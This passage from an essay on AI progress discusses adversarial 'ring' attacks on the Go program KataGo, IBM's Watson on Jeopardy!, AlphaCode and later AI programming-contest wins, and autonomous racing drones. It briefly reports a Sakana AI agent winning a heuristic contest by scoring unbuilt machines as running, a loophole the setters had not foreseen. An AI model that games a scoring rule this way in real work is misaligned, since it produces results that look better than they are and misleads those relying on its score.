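The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. With KataGo running 4,096 simulations a move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. Even at 10 million simulations a move, which take over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72 per cent of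 50 games.

This adversary beats KataGo, which beats professionals, but it loses to human amateurs who would lose badly to a professional. So even the players of a single board game can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. That is a reason to doubt the ranking of animals that the prerequisite claim depends on.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, learned it from records of the adversary's games and won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have used the trick against several other leading programs.

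KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. This worked against the original adversary, which at one point won none of 50 games. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of its games against the defended program at 4,096 simulations a move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer versions of this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the original type judged whether a group was safe by a local method that failed on large rings. They trained new adversaries against each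 defended program:

| Defence | How the adversary won | Defended program's simulations a move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Got KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2024 | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, from an adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
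| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring, from the adversary in the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | A ring, on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences gave some protection. The 81 per cent in the third row fell to 4 per cent when the defended program used 4,096 simulations a move, and the attacks generally took more effort than against the undefended KataGo. But each program still lost to some form of the ring, although Tseng and colleagues say that people can easily teach a novice to defend against it. The result for the vision transformer suggests that the type of network is not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only opponents like itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges. No later published defence appears to have held up against a newly trained adversary.

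The comparison with humans is arguably unfair. Nobody has frozen a professional's mind and played millions of games against it to look for blind spots, and such a search might well find some. A human who lost to a ring would also notice and stop falling for it, whereas KataGo's weights stay fixed between games, so part of the human advantage may come from continuing to learn. Even so, amateurs can see that a ring is in danger without special practice, and programs trained on many such rings still missed slightly different ones.

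A network can play brilliantly without having learned a concept that people find obvious, as the *Breakout* program that Zador and colleagues described did, and its average results won't reveal the gap. But this doesn't show that AI must match an animal to fix the problem. Tseng and colleagues propose training against many more kinds of attack, using methods that look for a wider range of strategies than ordinary self-play, or updating the program while opponents are still learning to beat it. Only the last resembles what Sutton admires in squirrels, and it could be done without building an artificial squirrel.

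## Jeopardy!: answering questions by scoring evidence

A Go program can produce its own practice games because the rules settle who has won. A general-knowledge quiz offers a machine much less help, since no simple rule can generate new questions or decide whether an answer is right. In 2011 IBM's computer system Watson nevertheless beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, probably the two best players in the history of the American television quiz *Jeopardy!*

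### A harder test than chess

Three contestants choose clues from a board with six categories of five clues each. After the host reads a clue aloud, a light shows that the players may press their buzzers. The first to press gets to answer and must phrase the answer as a question, such as "What is Ritalin?" A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the player's score, while a wrong one subtracts it and gives the others a chance. Three squares in each game hide a Daily Double, which only the player who picked it may answer, after placing a bet. In the last round, Final Jeopardy, the players bet on a single clue after seeing only its category.

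A chess program gets a complete description of the position and a fixed list of legal moves. *Jeopardy!* clues can be about anything, and many contain puns or allusions. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) mentions a category called "tutu much", which was about ballet, and a rhyming clue about where Pelé stores his ball (a "soccer locker"). The team found 2,500 different words for the type of thing the player had to name in 20,000 old clues. The 200 most common types covered less than half the clues, so the team couldn't prepare a list of possible answers for each type. Watson could answer fewer than 2 per cent of clues just by looking up the answer in a database.

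IBM already had a question-answering program that four people had been developing for six years. It got 13 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. Winners of the show typically beat their opponents to 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, averaged 62 and 92 per cent. IBM and the producers made the contest slightly easier for Watson by leaving out clues with pictures or sound and clues the host would have to explain.

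### From the clue to the buzzer

Ferrucci and colleagues describe a process with seven main steps:

1. Several programs analyse the clue's grammar, look for a word that gives the type of answer, and decide whether to split the clue into smaller questions.
2. Watson searches its stored text, which includes encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. It has no internet connection during a game.
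3. It extracts several hundred candidate answers from the results, for example by taking the titles of documents.
4. A quick check, such as whether a candidate is the right type of thing, reduces these to about 100.
5. Watson searches again for passages that mention each remaining candidate. More than 50 scoring programs then rate the evidence, looking at wording, grammar, dates, places and the reliability of the source.
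6. It merges candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines the scores into a confidence, which is an estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. It learned how to weigh the scores from old clues with known answers.
7. If its confidence in the best candidate is above a threshold, it buzzes.

The third step limits every later step, because scoring cannot select an answer that is not among the candidates. The correct answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues.

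One of the team's own examples is the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". A search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974", which makes both Nixon and Ford candidates. Suppose that Watergate is a third. The weights and scores in this table are invented, and four scorers stand in for the 50 or more that Watson used:

| Scorer | Weight | Nixon | Ford | Watergate |
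|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares words with the clue | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Has words in the same order | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Is the right type of answer ("he") | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Received the pardon | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Weighted total** | | 7.3 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| **Confidence** | | 82% | 15% | 1% |

Nixon's total is (1 × 0.9) + (1 × 0.8) + (2 × 1.0) + (4 × 0.9) = 7.3. A common way to turn a total *T* into a probability is 1 / (1 + e^(5.8 − *T*)), where 5.8 is another invented number that training would normally set. The first three scorers can't distinguish Nixon from Ford, because both are men and both names appear in the same sentence. The fourth compares the grammar of the clue and the passage to identify who pardoned whom, which puts Nixon well ahead.

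If the clue is worth $800, buzzing with 82 per cent confidence gains an average of (0.82 × 800) − (0.18 × 800) = $512. On this simple calculation, Watson should buzz whenever its confidence is above 50 per cent. But the best threshold also depends on the state of the game. Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues explain in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (2014) that a player with just under half the leader's score may have to buzz on the last ordinary clue even with a poor guess, because otherwise the leader is certain to win.

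A good part of Watson's success had nothing to do with language. Tesauro's team developed its betting strategy over millions of simulated games, which contained no clues and drew right and wrong answers at random at realistic rates. In these simulations, Watson won 50 per cent of games with simple rules for betting and choosing squares, and 70 per cent with its full strategy.

Answering one clue took two hours on a single processor. IBM cut the time to between three and five seconds by spreading the work over about 2,500 processor cores.

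Very little of this came from studying brains. According to Baker's *The programmer's dilemma*, David Ferrucci, who led the project, borrowed the loose idea that different parts of the brain specialise in different jobs, but he did not look into how a real brain works. Another IBM scientist, Dharmendra Modha, was simulating a brain with 700 million artificial neurons at the time, and hoped to map a cat's brain, then a monkey's and eventually a human's. Ferrucci couldn't wait for that research because he needed a working player in about two years.

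In an essay that Darwinian Conservatism (2015) quotes, Jennings nevertheless said he felt that his brain was doing "more or less the same thing" as Watson. He may be right about the decision to buzz, which for both depended on feeling or calculating that an answer was good enough. But people can't observe how they retrieve a name from memory, so his impression is weak evidence about the rest of the process.

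### The match and the Toronto answer

In the autumn of 2010, Watson played 55 practice games against strong former champions and won 39. The televised match in February 2011 had only two games, which Ferrucci's team had already said would be too few to measure how well Watson answered questions. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600. *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’* (Markoff, 2011) reports that IBM's researchers admitted the result might have depended on the final clue if Jennings had won a late Daily Double.

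Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second-largest is named after a battle in that war. Both humans correctly answered Chicago, which has O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", where the question marks showed that its confidence was very low. In an ordinary round it would probably not have buzzed, but in Final Jeopardy it had to answer.

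Watson lost only $947, probably because it had little reason to risk more. It had $36,681 and Rutter, in second place, had $5,400, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. Watson's low confidence in Toronto doesn't explain the small bet, because players bet before they see the clue.

CIO Insight's *IBM's Watson Wins Jeopardy Match, Despite U.S. Geography Stumble* summarises Ferrucci's reasons for the answer. Category names "only weakly suggest" the type of answer, so Watson gave them little weight. It would have given more weight to American cities if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". Several places in the United States are also called Toronto, and the Canadian Toronto has an American League baseball team. Chicago was Watson's second choice.

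A person reads "U.S. Cities" as a condition that the answer must satisfy, so other evidence can't make up for a city being in Canada. Watson treated the category as one more piece of evidence and gave it little weight. Over thousands of clues this made sense, because many categories are jokes or only hint at the subject. But Watson couldn't detect that this one was meant literally.

The clue was also difficult because none of its words has a strong and specific connection to Chicago (The New Atlantis, 2011). Solving it means thinking of cities with two airports, recalling how each airport got its name and checking both names against the clue. Watson could split some clues into parts, but here it didn't find enough evidence to rank Chicago first.

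The same article understates Watson by calling it essentially a search engine with some basic language processing. Ferrucci's team had tested a system based only on text search, and its scores were a poor guide to whether its answers were right, a serious weakness in a game that penalises wrong answers. Watson's confidence scores often stopped it from giving wrong answers. For a clue about the victims of Voldemort, the villain in the Harry Potter books, it gave Harry Potter 37 per cent and Voldemort 20 per cent, and did not buzz.

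### The dispute over the buzzer

Watson could not see or hear. Gondek (2010), who worked on Watson, explains in *How Watson “sees,” “hears,” and “speaks” to play Jeopardy!* that it received each clue as text when the clue appeared on the board, and an electronic signal when the buzzers opened. It then had to press an ordinary buzzer with a mechanical thumb. Gondek adds that the best human players anticipate the end of the host's sentence instead of waiting for the light that shows the buzzers are open, so they can press sooner than Watson at its fastest.

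This is true, but very difficult to do consistently. When Watson was confident, it could press as little as 10 milliseconds after the signal, according to Markoff. To beat it, a human had to press within that hundredth of a second. Anyone who pressed too early was locked out for about a quarter of a second (Ferrucci's team says half a second), by which time Watson had usually buzzed. In one round, Watson was first on 24 of the 30 clues. Tesauro and colleagues estimated that when Watson and two players of Jennings's standard all tried to buzz, Watson would win about 70 per cent of the time, compared with a third in an equal race.

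The day after the final broadcast, Aaronson (2011) wrote that nobody needed another demonstration that computers react faster than people. He would have preferred the contestants to take turns, and suggested that IBM could at least have delayed Watson's buzzer by a tenth of a second. A reader defended IBM for following the show's normal rules. Aaronson replied that sending Watson the clues electronically was already a reasonable accommodation, and that giving the humans a chance on the buzzer would have been another.

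Without the buzzer, the match might have been close. Tesauro's team estimated that the ten best human players try to answer 85.5 per cent of clues and get 91.5 per cent of those right, so they can correctly answer about 78 per cent of all clues. In 2010 Ferrucci's team reported that Watson could attempt 70 per cent of clues and get about 85 per cent of those right, or about 60 per cent of all clues. Watson improved before the match, so these figures don't show who would have won. But they suggest that Jennings and Rutter may have been at least as good as Watson at answering questions, and lost largely because of its speed and betting. Watson surpassed people at *Jeopardy!* under the show's rules, but Go is a clearer counterexample to the claim that AI must match a worm or a fly first.

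### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle made a different objection in a Wall Street Journal article, "Watson Doesn't Know It Won on 'Jeopardy!'", quoted in Warthen's *Just FYI*. He relied on his Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows only English sits in a room and follows English instructions for manipulating Chinese characters. His replies convince people outside that someone in the room understands Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle argues that computers likewise manipulate symbols by rules without understanding what they mean. On this view, Watson did not understand the clues, its answers or the fact that it was playing a game.

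Searle may be right about that, but the prerequisite claim concerns what machines can do. Wikipedia's *Chinese room* notes that his argument places no limit on how much intelligence a machine can display. It also gives no reason to start with a worm. If running a program is never enough for understanding, a perfect digital simulation of a worm's nervous system would not produce understanding, and neither would one of a human brain.

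A lack of understanding matters more to the claim when it causes mistakes. For one clue, contestants had to name what was unusual about the anatomy of George Eyser, a gymnast who won a gold medal in 1904. Watson answered "leg", but the correct answer was that Eyser was missing a leg. Searle's argument would apply equally to a machine that never made such mistakes, so it can't explain why Watson made this one.

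### Watson in medicine

IBM hoped to use Watson's technology to help doctors, and Markoff thought the match had already shown its "facility with medical diagnosis". He cited a clue about a sleep disorder that can make people nod off while standing up, which Watson identified as narcolepsy. The clue gave Watson the important symptom, whereas a doctor has to decide which of a patient's complaints matter, what to ask and which tests to order.

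IBM later sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, a product that recommended cancer treatments. In 2018 the medical news site Stat obtained internal IBM documents that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations", according to Fortune (2018), although no patients were harmed. According to the documents, the errors arose because the product was trained on a few hypothetical cases and the recommendations of a few specialists (Becker's Hospital Review, *IBM’s Watson recommended ‘unsafe and incorrect’ cancer treatments, STAT report finds*). IBM disputed the report and said that the product used data from real patients. Cancer Health's *IBM's Supercomputer Allegedly Made Often Inaccurate Cancer Treatment Recommendations* also mentions some favourable results, including studies at a 2017 cancer conference.

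IBM had thousands of old clues from the quiz, nearly all with one agreed answer, and Watson needed these to learn how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Cancer treatment offers far fewer clear examples. Specialists may disagree about the best treatment, and it can take years to find out whether it worked.

Ferrucci's team had seen a milder form of this problem in 2008, when they tried Watson's method on a standard set of research questions. It got about 35 per cent right, compared with more than 50 per cent on *Jeopardy!* clues. After they added parts from older programs and retrained the scoring on examples of the new questions, it got more than 60 per cent right. The method could transfer to another set of factual questions, but only with new components and examples. A system with general intelligence should need much less rebuilding to switch between kinds of question.

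Aaronson joked in 2011 that Watson had reduced his estimate of the time until the singularity from 5,000 years to 4,000. He also wondered how many more steps as big as the one from chess to *Jeopardy!* it would take to pass the Turing test, and suggested it might be 100 or 1,000. LLMs now answer *Jeopardy!* clues by generating text from what they learned in training, sometimes with a web search, and the same model can answer questions on most other subjects.

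## Programming contests: from mass sampling to perfect scores

LLMs can also write computer programs. Programming contests make it fairly easy to compare LLMs with people, because a contest server can check a program by running it.

Entrants usually get five to ten problems and about three hours to solve them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a problem called "Backspace". The program receives two strings of letters and must decide whether someone could produce the second by typing the first from left to right and pressing backspace in place of some of the letters. For instance, pressing backspace instead of the first and fourth letters of "ababa" produces "ba".

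A five-letter string gives only 32 combinations to try, but the strings can have 100,000 letters and the program has two seconds. It therefore needs a shortcut, such as comparing the strings from the end. If the last letters match, the program moves one letter to the left in both strings. If they don't, it crosses out the last two letters of the first string, because pressing backspace instead of a letter also deletes the letter before it. The answer is yes if every letter of the second string has a match.

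The problem statement includes a few example inputs with the correct outputs. The server then runs each submission on hidden tests, which include awkward cases and very large inputs, and reports whether the program passed them all. Slow work and wrong submissions lower an entrant's ranking. The organisers write new problems for each contest, so nobody can win just by remembering old answers.

### AlphaCode

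Li and colleagues work at DeepMind, and their system, AlphaCode, was the first to do about as well as a typical contest entrant. It worked in five steps:

1. The team trained a language model on 715 gigabytes of public code, then on 13,328 old contest problems with people's right and wrong solutions.
2. For each new problem, the model generated up to a million programs. The team attached random topic and difficulty labels to the problem to make the programs more varied.
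3. AlphaCode ran every program on the example inputs and discarded those that gave a wrong output, usually about 99 per cent.
4. A second model made up more inputs. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on them and grouped together the programs that gave the same outputs.
5. It submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest group and stopping after ten submissions.

The grouping works because programs can be wrong in many different ways, whereas correct programs all behave alike and so tend to form a large group.

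Suppose only one in 10,000 of the model's programs is correct. A million programs should then include about 100 correct ones, all of which will pass the example tests. If 10,000 programs pass in total, one in 100 of them is correct. Suppose also that six common mistakes each produce a group of more than 100 programs. The correct programs then form the seventh-largest group, and AlphaCode's seventh submission solves the problem.

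| How AlphaCode picks its ten submissions | Programs to pick from | Correct ones | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all the programs | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1% |
| At random from those that pass the example tests | 10,000 | 100 | 10% |
| One from each of the ten largest groups | 10 | 1 | 100% |

The team tested AlphaCode on ten past contests from the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 human entrants. On average it finished 54.3 per cent of the way down the ranking, slightly below the middle. Its position in individual contests ranged from 21 to 74 per cent. Because these were simulations, the team had to estimate the time penalties. The average would be 48 per cent under the most favourable assumptions and 77 per cent under the least favourable.

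AlphaCode's estimated rating was nevertheless higher than those of 72 per cent of people who had entered a contest in the previous six months. Li and colleagues suggest this is because stronger programmers enter more often. Most programmers never enter contests, so neither figure compares AlphaCode with programmers in general. Li told GeekWire that AlphaCode solved around 30 per cent of problems within ten submissions, while top programmers solved more than 90 per cent with one.

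### Davis's criticisms and Aaronson's dog

Aaronson worked through some of the problems himself and was astounded. In one, the solver had to recognise a set of equations behind a story about singers. When the number of singers doubles, the standard method that students learn for such equations takes about eight times as long, while the method AlphaCode found takes only about twice as long.

Aaronson knew about the million attempts and the mediocre ranking. But compared with AI 20 to 25 years earlier, he wrote, it was as if a dog were now holding meaningful conversations in English and people were complaining about its grammar. The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that AlphaCode was perhaps more like a dog that speaks very eloquently but is hardly better than other dogs at reasoning over longer periods.

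The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2022), in *A short comment on AlphaCode*, also called the system astonishing, but he saw a substantial component of "monkeys typing Hamlet" in its method. AlphaCode depended completely on the example inputs and outputs, and he estimated that without them its success rate would fall by a factor of about 100, whereas human programmers could usually manage with a little more work. He also noted that people had written the filtering code, and that the test inputs had the same layout in every problem he looked at, so a different layout might have broken the system.

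Davis also worried about longer programs. AlphaCode needed a million attempts per problem to solve about a third of problems with 20-line programs, and he thought that a 200-line program might need 10^60. To see how the number could grow so fast, suppose a 20-line program consists of ten steps and the model gets each step right a quarter of the time. It will get all ten right about once in 4^10 attempts, or roughly a million. A 200-line program has 100 such steps, so it needs 4^100 attempts, or about 10^60.

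Davis admitted that nobody could be sure of this without trying. One of Aaronson's colleagues made a similar point by comparing AlphaCode to a quantum computer without error correction, which becomes less likely to finish a calculation correctly as the calculation gets longer.

The system would need far fewer attempts if it could correct errors along the way. If it could check each step before starting the next, it would need about four attempts per step, or 400 for the whole 200-line program. Real programs seldom allow such clean checks, but even imperfect checks can save an enormous number of attempts. LLMs now routinely write programs much longer than 200 lines.

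### Reasoning, testing and revising

Developers made this possible partly by training models to reason at length. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, so it can try an approach, detect that it fails and start again. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, and a computer runs each solution against tests. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of working that led to correct solutions. Developers can also let the model run its code, read the results and revise the code before submitting it.

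A commenter on Aaronson's blog observed in 2022 that it was much less clear what could replace self-play for writing programs. Tests can partly replace it, because they let a computer score the model's attempts without a human judge. But someone still has to supply the problems and make sure the tests are good.

*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) separates the effect of training from that of revision. The project used 22,000 problems to specialise two of Nvidia's language models, and tested them on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. The smaller model scored 130 points at first, and 291 after training on model-written examples of reasoning followed by reinforcement learning. When it also generated varied solutions, evaluated them and refined them over several rounds, it scored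 468, above the gold-medal threshold of 438.3.

Revision therefore added 177 points and training added 161. The larger model reached 502 points without reinforcement learning in its specialised training. Like AlphaCode, this method generates many different solutions, but it can now use the failures of each round to guide the next.

### The contests of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's 2024 system was in the 49th percentile at the IOI and narrowly missed a bronze medal, but its 2025 system ranked sixth against 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

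In September 2025, teams of three university students competed on 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in Baku. The best human team, from St Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the contest archive CPHOF. OpenAI's system solved all 12. GPT-5, which was already publicly available, solved 11 of them, and an experimental model solved the last after nine submissions. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 problems in a combined 677 minutes, which would have put it second among the university teams.

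The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports OpenAI's statement that its system received the same PDF of problems as the students, had the same five hours and sent its programs to an official ICPC judge. These conditions are fair for comparing results, but the two sides didn't have equal resources. The three students on a team share one computer, whereas OpenAI ran several models together.

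The ICPC now lists its next world finals, which it still calls the 2026 finals, for 4–9 April 2027. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* had given the dates as 15–20 November 2026.

AtCoder, a Japanese contest website, holds finals in two divisions. The algorithm division has problems with exact solutions. In the heuristic division, entrants compete for the best score on an open-ended problem, such as making a complicated schedule, where the perfect solution is usually out of reach. In 2025 an OpenAI model competed against 12 people in the heuristic division. It led for most of the ten-hour contest, but the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak overtook it and won. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were not yet good enough for the algorithm division at the time.

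AI won a less exclusive heuristic contest that December. CNews' *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026) describes how an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI finished ahead of 804 people in four hours. Its calls to models from OpenAI and Google cost about $1,300. The task was to plan the production of machines that make other machines. The agent valued machines that were not yet running as if they already were, which the problem setters had not anticipated. It did not usually do this well, and its results across several contests would have ranked it only 66th among active users.

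At the AtCoder finals in July 2026, OpenAI won both divisions. For the heuristic division, the organisers had chosen a problem they expected to favour people, but Dębiak guessed that the human finalists would have needed at least a few more days to match the AI's score. In the algorithm division, OpenAI's system had no internet access. It solved three of the five problems fairly easily, but after two hours it had failed several times at the other two. It solved one of these after about three hours and the other later in the seven-hour contest. It finished with 8,300 points to the best human's 4,300.

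OpenAI sponsored the event, which is a reason for some caution, but the contest was public and the human finalists were among the best in the world. The AI solved two problems that none of the 12 finalists solved.

Ginsburg reports that at the IOI in August, a version of the larger Nvidia model prepared specially for the contest scored 535.4 out of 600 under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions as the students. The best student, Xu Qiwen, scored 498.27, a figure that Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026) also gives.

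### Learning from what people wrote

All of these systems learned from people. AlphaCode's contest data alone included about 12 million human submissions, a little over a third of them correct, and later models learned from much larger collections of text. A defender of the prerequisite claim can therefore object that animal intelligence did come first, because evolution had to produce simple animals, and eventually people, before anyone could write the programs these systems learned from.

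The objection is right that these systems needed data produced by human intelligence. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, but a system can't learn to read a problem in English without examples of English, which people had to write.

But the prerequisite claim is about what engineers have to build first. A steam engine may burn coal, which formed from ancient plants, but nobody had to build an artificial plant first. Similarly, a machine can need text written by people without anyone first having to build a machine that matches a worm or a fly. These systems won their contests while biologists still had no complete working copy of either animal.

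Reinforcement learning can take a system beyond imitating people, because it rewards the system for writing code that passes the tests, whether or not any person would have written that code. Sutton's complaint that LLMs learn only what people would say therefore applies less well to this stage of training than to learning from text. A system that only imitated people would struggle to surpass them, and AlphaCode's place near the middle of the rankings seemed to fit that limit. But OpenAI's system solved two AtCoder problems that none of the human finalists solved, so it could not have copied their solutions. It probably combined known techniques in new ways, as good human programmers do.

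Machines' dependence on human data suggests that they will have more trouble where such data is scarce. Code is nearly ideal for them because people have published so much of it and a computer can check the results. But much of what people know is never written down, such as how to keep your balance when you step off a kerb. That is a better reason to doubt that AI is close to general intelligence than the fact that nobody has built an artificial worm.

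### From contests to software work

Contest problems are unusually self-contained. The entrant gets a complete description, writes a fairly short program from scratch and doesn't have to maintain it. Programmers at companies more often change large programs that other people wrote and that someone else will have to maintain. Sam Skjonsberg, an engineer at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told GeekWire that AlphaCode's contest results did not show how easy its code was to understand.

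Deciding what a program should do is often harder than writing it. A software developer commented on Aaronson's blog that he most often struggled to work out what problem the customer actually wanted solved. Aaronson agreed and expected this to be harder for AI as well. When he told a nine-year-old about AlphaCode, she asked whether it could write a program to draw her dad's bottom. She also asked how the program would fit the drawing on the screen, whose size a contest problem would have specified.

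Passing tests is also weaker evidence than it seems. When Li and colleagues examined 50 programs that had passed every test in an early version of their data, 62 per cent were wrong. They cut the figure to 4 per cent by adding many more tests and dropping problems with too few, although many of the remaining programs were too slow. Contest organisers work hard on their hidden tests, but tests for ordinary software often miss things that users care about, so a model can pass them all and still produce a bad program.

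Contest skill should therefore carry over fairly well to self-contained jobs with good tests, such as making a slow calculation faster. Heuristic contests are closer to ordinary work than AlphaCode's problems were, because they last longer and often resemble real planning problems in industry, but they still provide a complete description and an automatic score. Understanding AI wrote that the 2026 finals were probably the last in which people had a realistic chance of beating the best AI, but that human programmers were not obsolete, "at least not yet".

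A programming contest is a narrow task, but the systems that win are harder to classify. AlphaGo could play only Go, and Watson needed some rebuilding for each new kind of question. The Nvidia system for the IOI was also a specialist, but OpenAI says it did not train its systems specifically for each competition. GPT-5 can solve ICPC problems, and it can also draft a letter or explain a tax rule. OpenAI may still have trained its systems on many contest problems, because they come with ready-made tests.

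A model like this is closer than a collection of systems that each excel at one task to the single system in Rapaport's description of AGI. It also weakens the claim that AI must in practice match an animal first, because developers achieved this breadth without doing so. How much it weakens the claim depends on whether they can extend the same methods to work that a computer cannot score.

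## How machines do at what animals do

Animals stay upright, dodge predators and find food. Researchers have tested machines on several of these tasks, and the results depend heavily on the task. A sceptic might expect machines to do worst at them, because Go programs and LLMs do best where a computer can score their practice or where people have written a great deal down, and animals have neither advantage.

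### What a fly can do

A fruit fly weighs about a milligram and has a brain less than a millimetre wide. In flight, its whole body uses a fraction of a milliwatt, and it beats its wings about 200 times a second. *Like mini fighter pilots, fruit flies can execute hairpin turns* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reports that a fly can respond to a looming shadow by rolling more than 90 degrees in less than two wingbeats, or under a hundredth of a second. *Flies bank like fighter jets to evade attack* (Physics Today, 2014) puts the change in flight direction at around 5,000 degrees a second, about five times the rate biologists had measured when flies steered towards a target.

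These figures don't include the time a fly needs to notice the threat. *Landing maneuvers of houseflies on vertical and inverted surfaces* (Balebail, Raja and Sane, 2019) gives a delay of about 40 milliseconds for a housefly chasing something it sees. People take about 200 milliseconds. A hand moving at two metres a second travels 8 cm in the fly's reaction time and 40 cm in a person's.

Flies stay upright by combining several senses. *Sensory fusion in the hoverfly righting reflex* reports that upside-down hoverflies righted themselves even in the dark. When they were lit from below and their antennae were not intact, they began to turn over, then turned back and flew upside down. To find food by smell, a fly typically heads upwind when it meets an odour and sweeps from side to side when it loses the trail.

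Flies also land on ceilings, but of the 32 houseflies that Balebail's team filmed doing so, 15 hit the ceiling head first. The team had chilled the flies unconscious beforehand and filmed them in a box 5 cm wide, so flies may land better in ordinary conditions. In the feet-first landings, faster flies generally started to brake further from the ceiling, as they would if they braked at a fixed time before impact.

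A fly can estimate how soon it will reach a surface without knowing its speed or distance. Suppose it approaches a mark of width *s* at speed *v* from distance *d*. The mark fills an angle of roughly *s*/*d*, which grows at a rate of *sv*/*d*². Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives *d*/*v*, the time left before impact. If the mark is 1 cm wide and 4 cm away, and the fly is moving at 0.4 metres a second, the angle is 0.25 radians and grows by 2.5 radians a second, so the fly has a tenth of a second left.

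### Drones that beat champion pilots

In drone racing, pilots wear goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone, and steer it through a course of gates. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift, from the University of Zurich, raced three human champions indoors. It won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time, and its developers published the results in 2023. According to *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026), Swift used a stereo camera, and its developers needed an external motion-tracking system to train part of its software.

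The Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League set stricter conditions in April 2025. The organisers supplied the drones, each with a single camera and an inertial sensor, which measures rotation and acceleration. They banned external tracking and did not let teams measure the track precisely. The drones had to fly two laps through 11 gates, each with an opening 1.5 metres wide, in a hall 100 metres long.

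Bahnam's team, from Delft University of Technology, won. Its drone worked in three steps:

1. A neural network picked out the gates in the camera image.
2. Software compared the gates with a map of the course, and combined this with the inertial sensor and a model of the drone's physics to estimate its position and speed.
3. A second network turned the estimate into motor commands 500 times a second.

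The second network had three layers of 64 units, so it was smaller than the worm's nervous system. The team trained it by reinforcement learning in a simulator that randomly varied the drone's properties, so that the network could still work when the real drone differed from the simulated one.

The drone reached 100 km/h and beat three world-champion pilots in a knockout tournament. The official results give no finishing times for the three pilots in their races against it, so the margins can't be calculated. But the drone's best time in the knockout was 16.59 seconds, and the best human time was 19.14. Other AI teams did much worse. Two lost to human pilots in the quarter-finals, and *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), another entrant's account, reports a top speed of only 43.2 km/h in the main time trial.

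The contest is good evidence because the winning team did not choose the track, the hardware or the opponents. It also included a separate race between four autonomous drones, in which the Delft drone came third because it had no means of avoiding collisions. *On Your Own* (2025) still lists races between several drones and people among the open problems.

Throughout its life, a fly avoids moving objects in places it has no map of. It also feeds itself, finds mates and lands on nearly anything. The Delft drone surpassed people at racing, a difficult flying task, without coming close to this range of abilities. For narrow tasks, it is therefore another counterexample to the claim that AI must match simple animals before it can surpass humans. It is an especially useful counterexample because racing requires fast perception and movement, which Moravec's paradox predicts would be hard for machines.

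### Where copying an insect helps

Designers of racing drones can ignore how insects work because the drones can carry a powerful computer. The Delft drone's onboard computer draws roughly 10 to 25 watts, more than 10,000 times as much as a whole fruit fly uses in flight. A drone that weighs a few grams can't carry a battery big enough to run such a computer, so its designers have a stronger reason to borrow from insects.

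In 2024, another Delft team demonstrated a 56-gram drone that found its way home somewhat as ants are thought to. It stored occasional panoramic pictures on the way out. To return, it flew the distance it had measured between two pictures, then adjusted its position until the view matched the stored one, which stopped small errors from building up. It could retrace 100 metres using less than a kilobyte of memory, while a detailed three-dimensional map would need far more.

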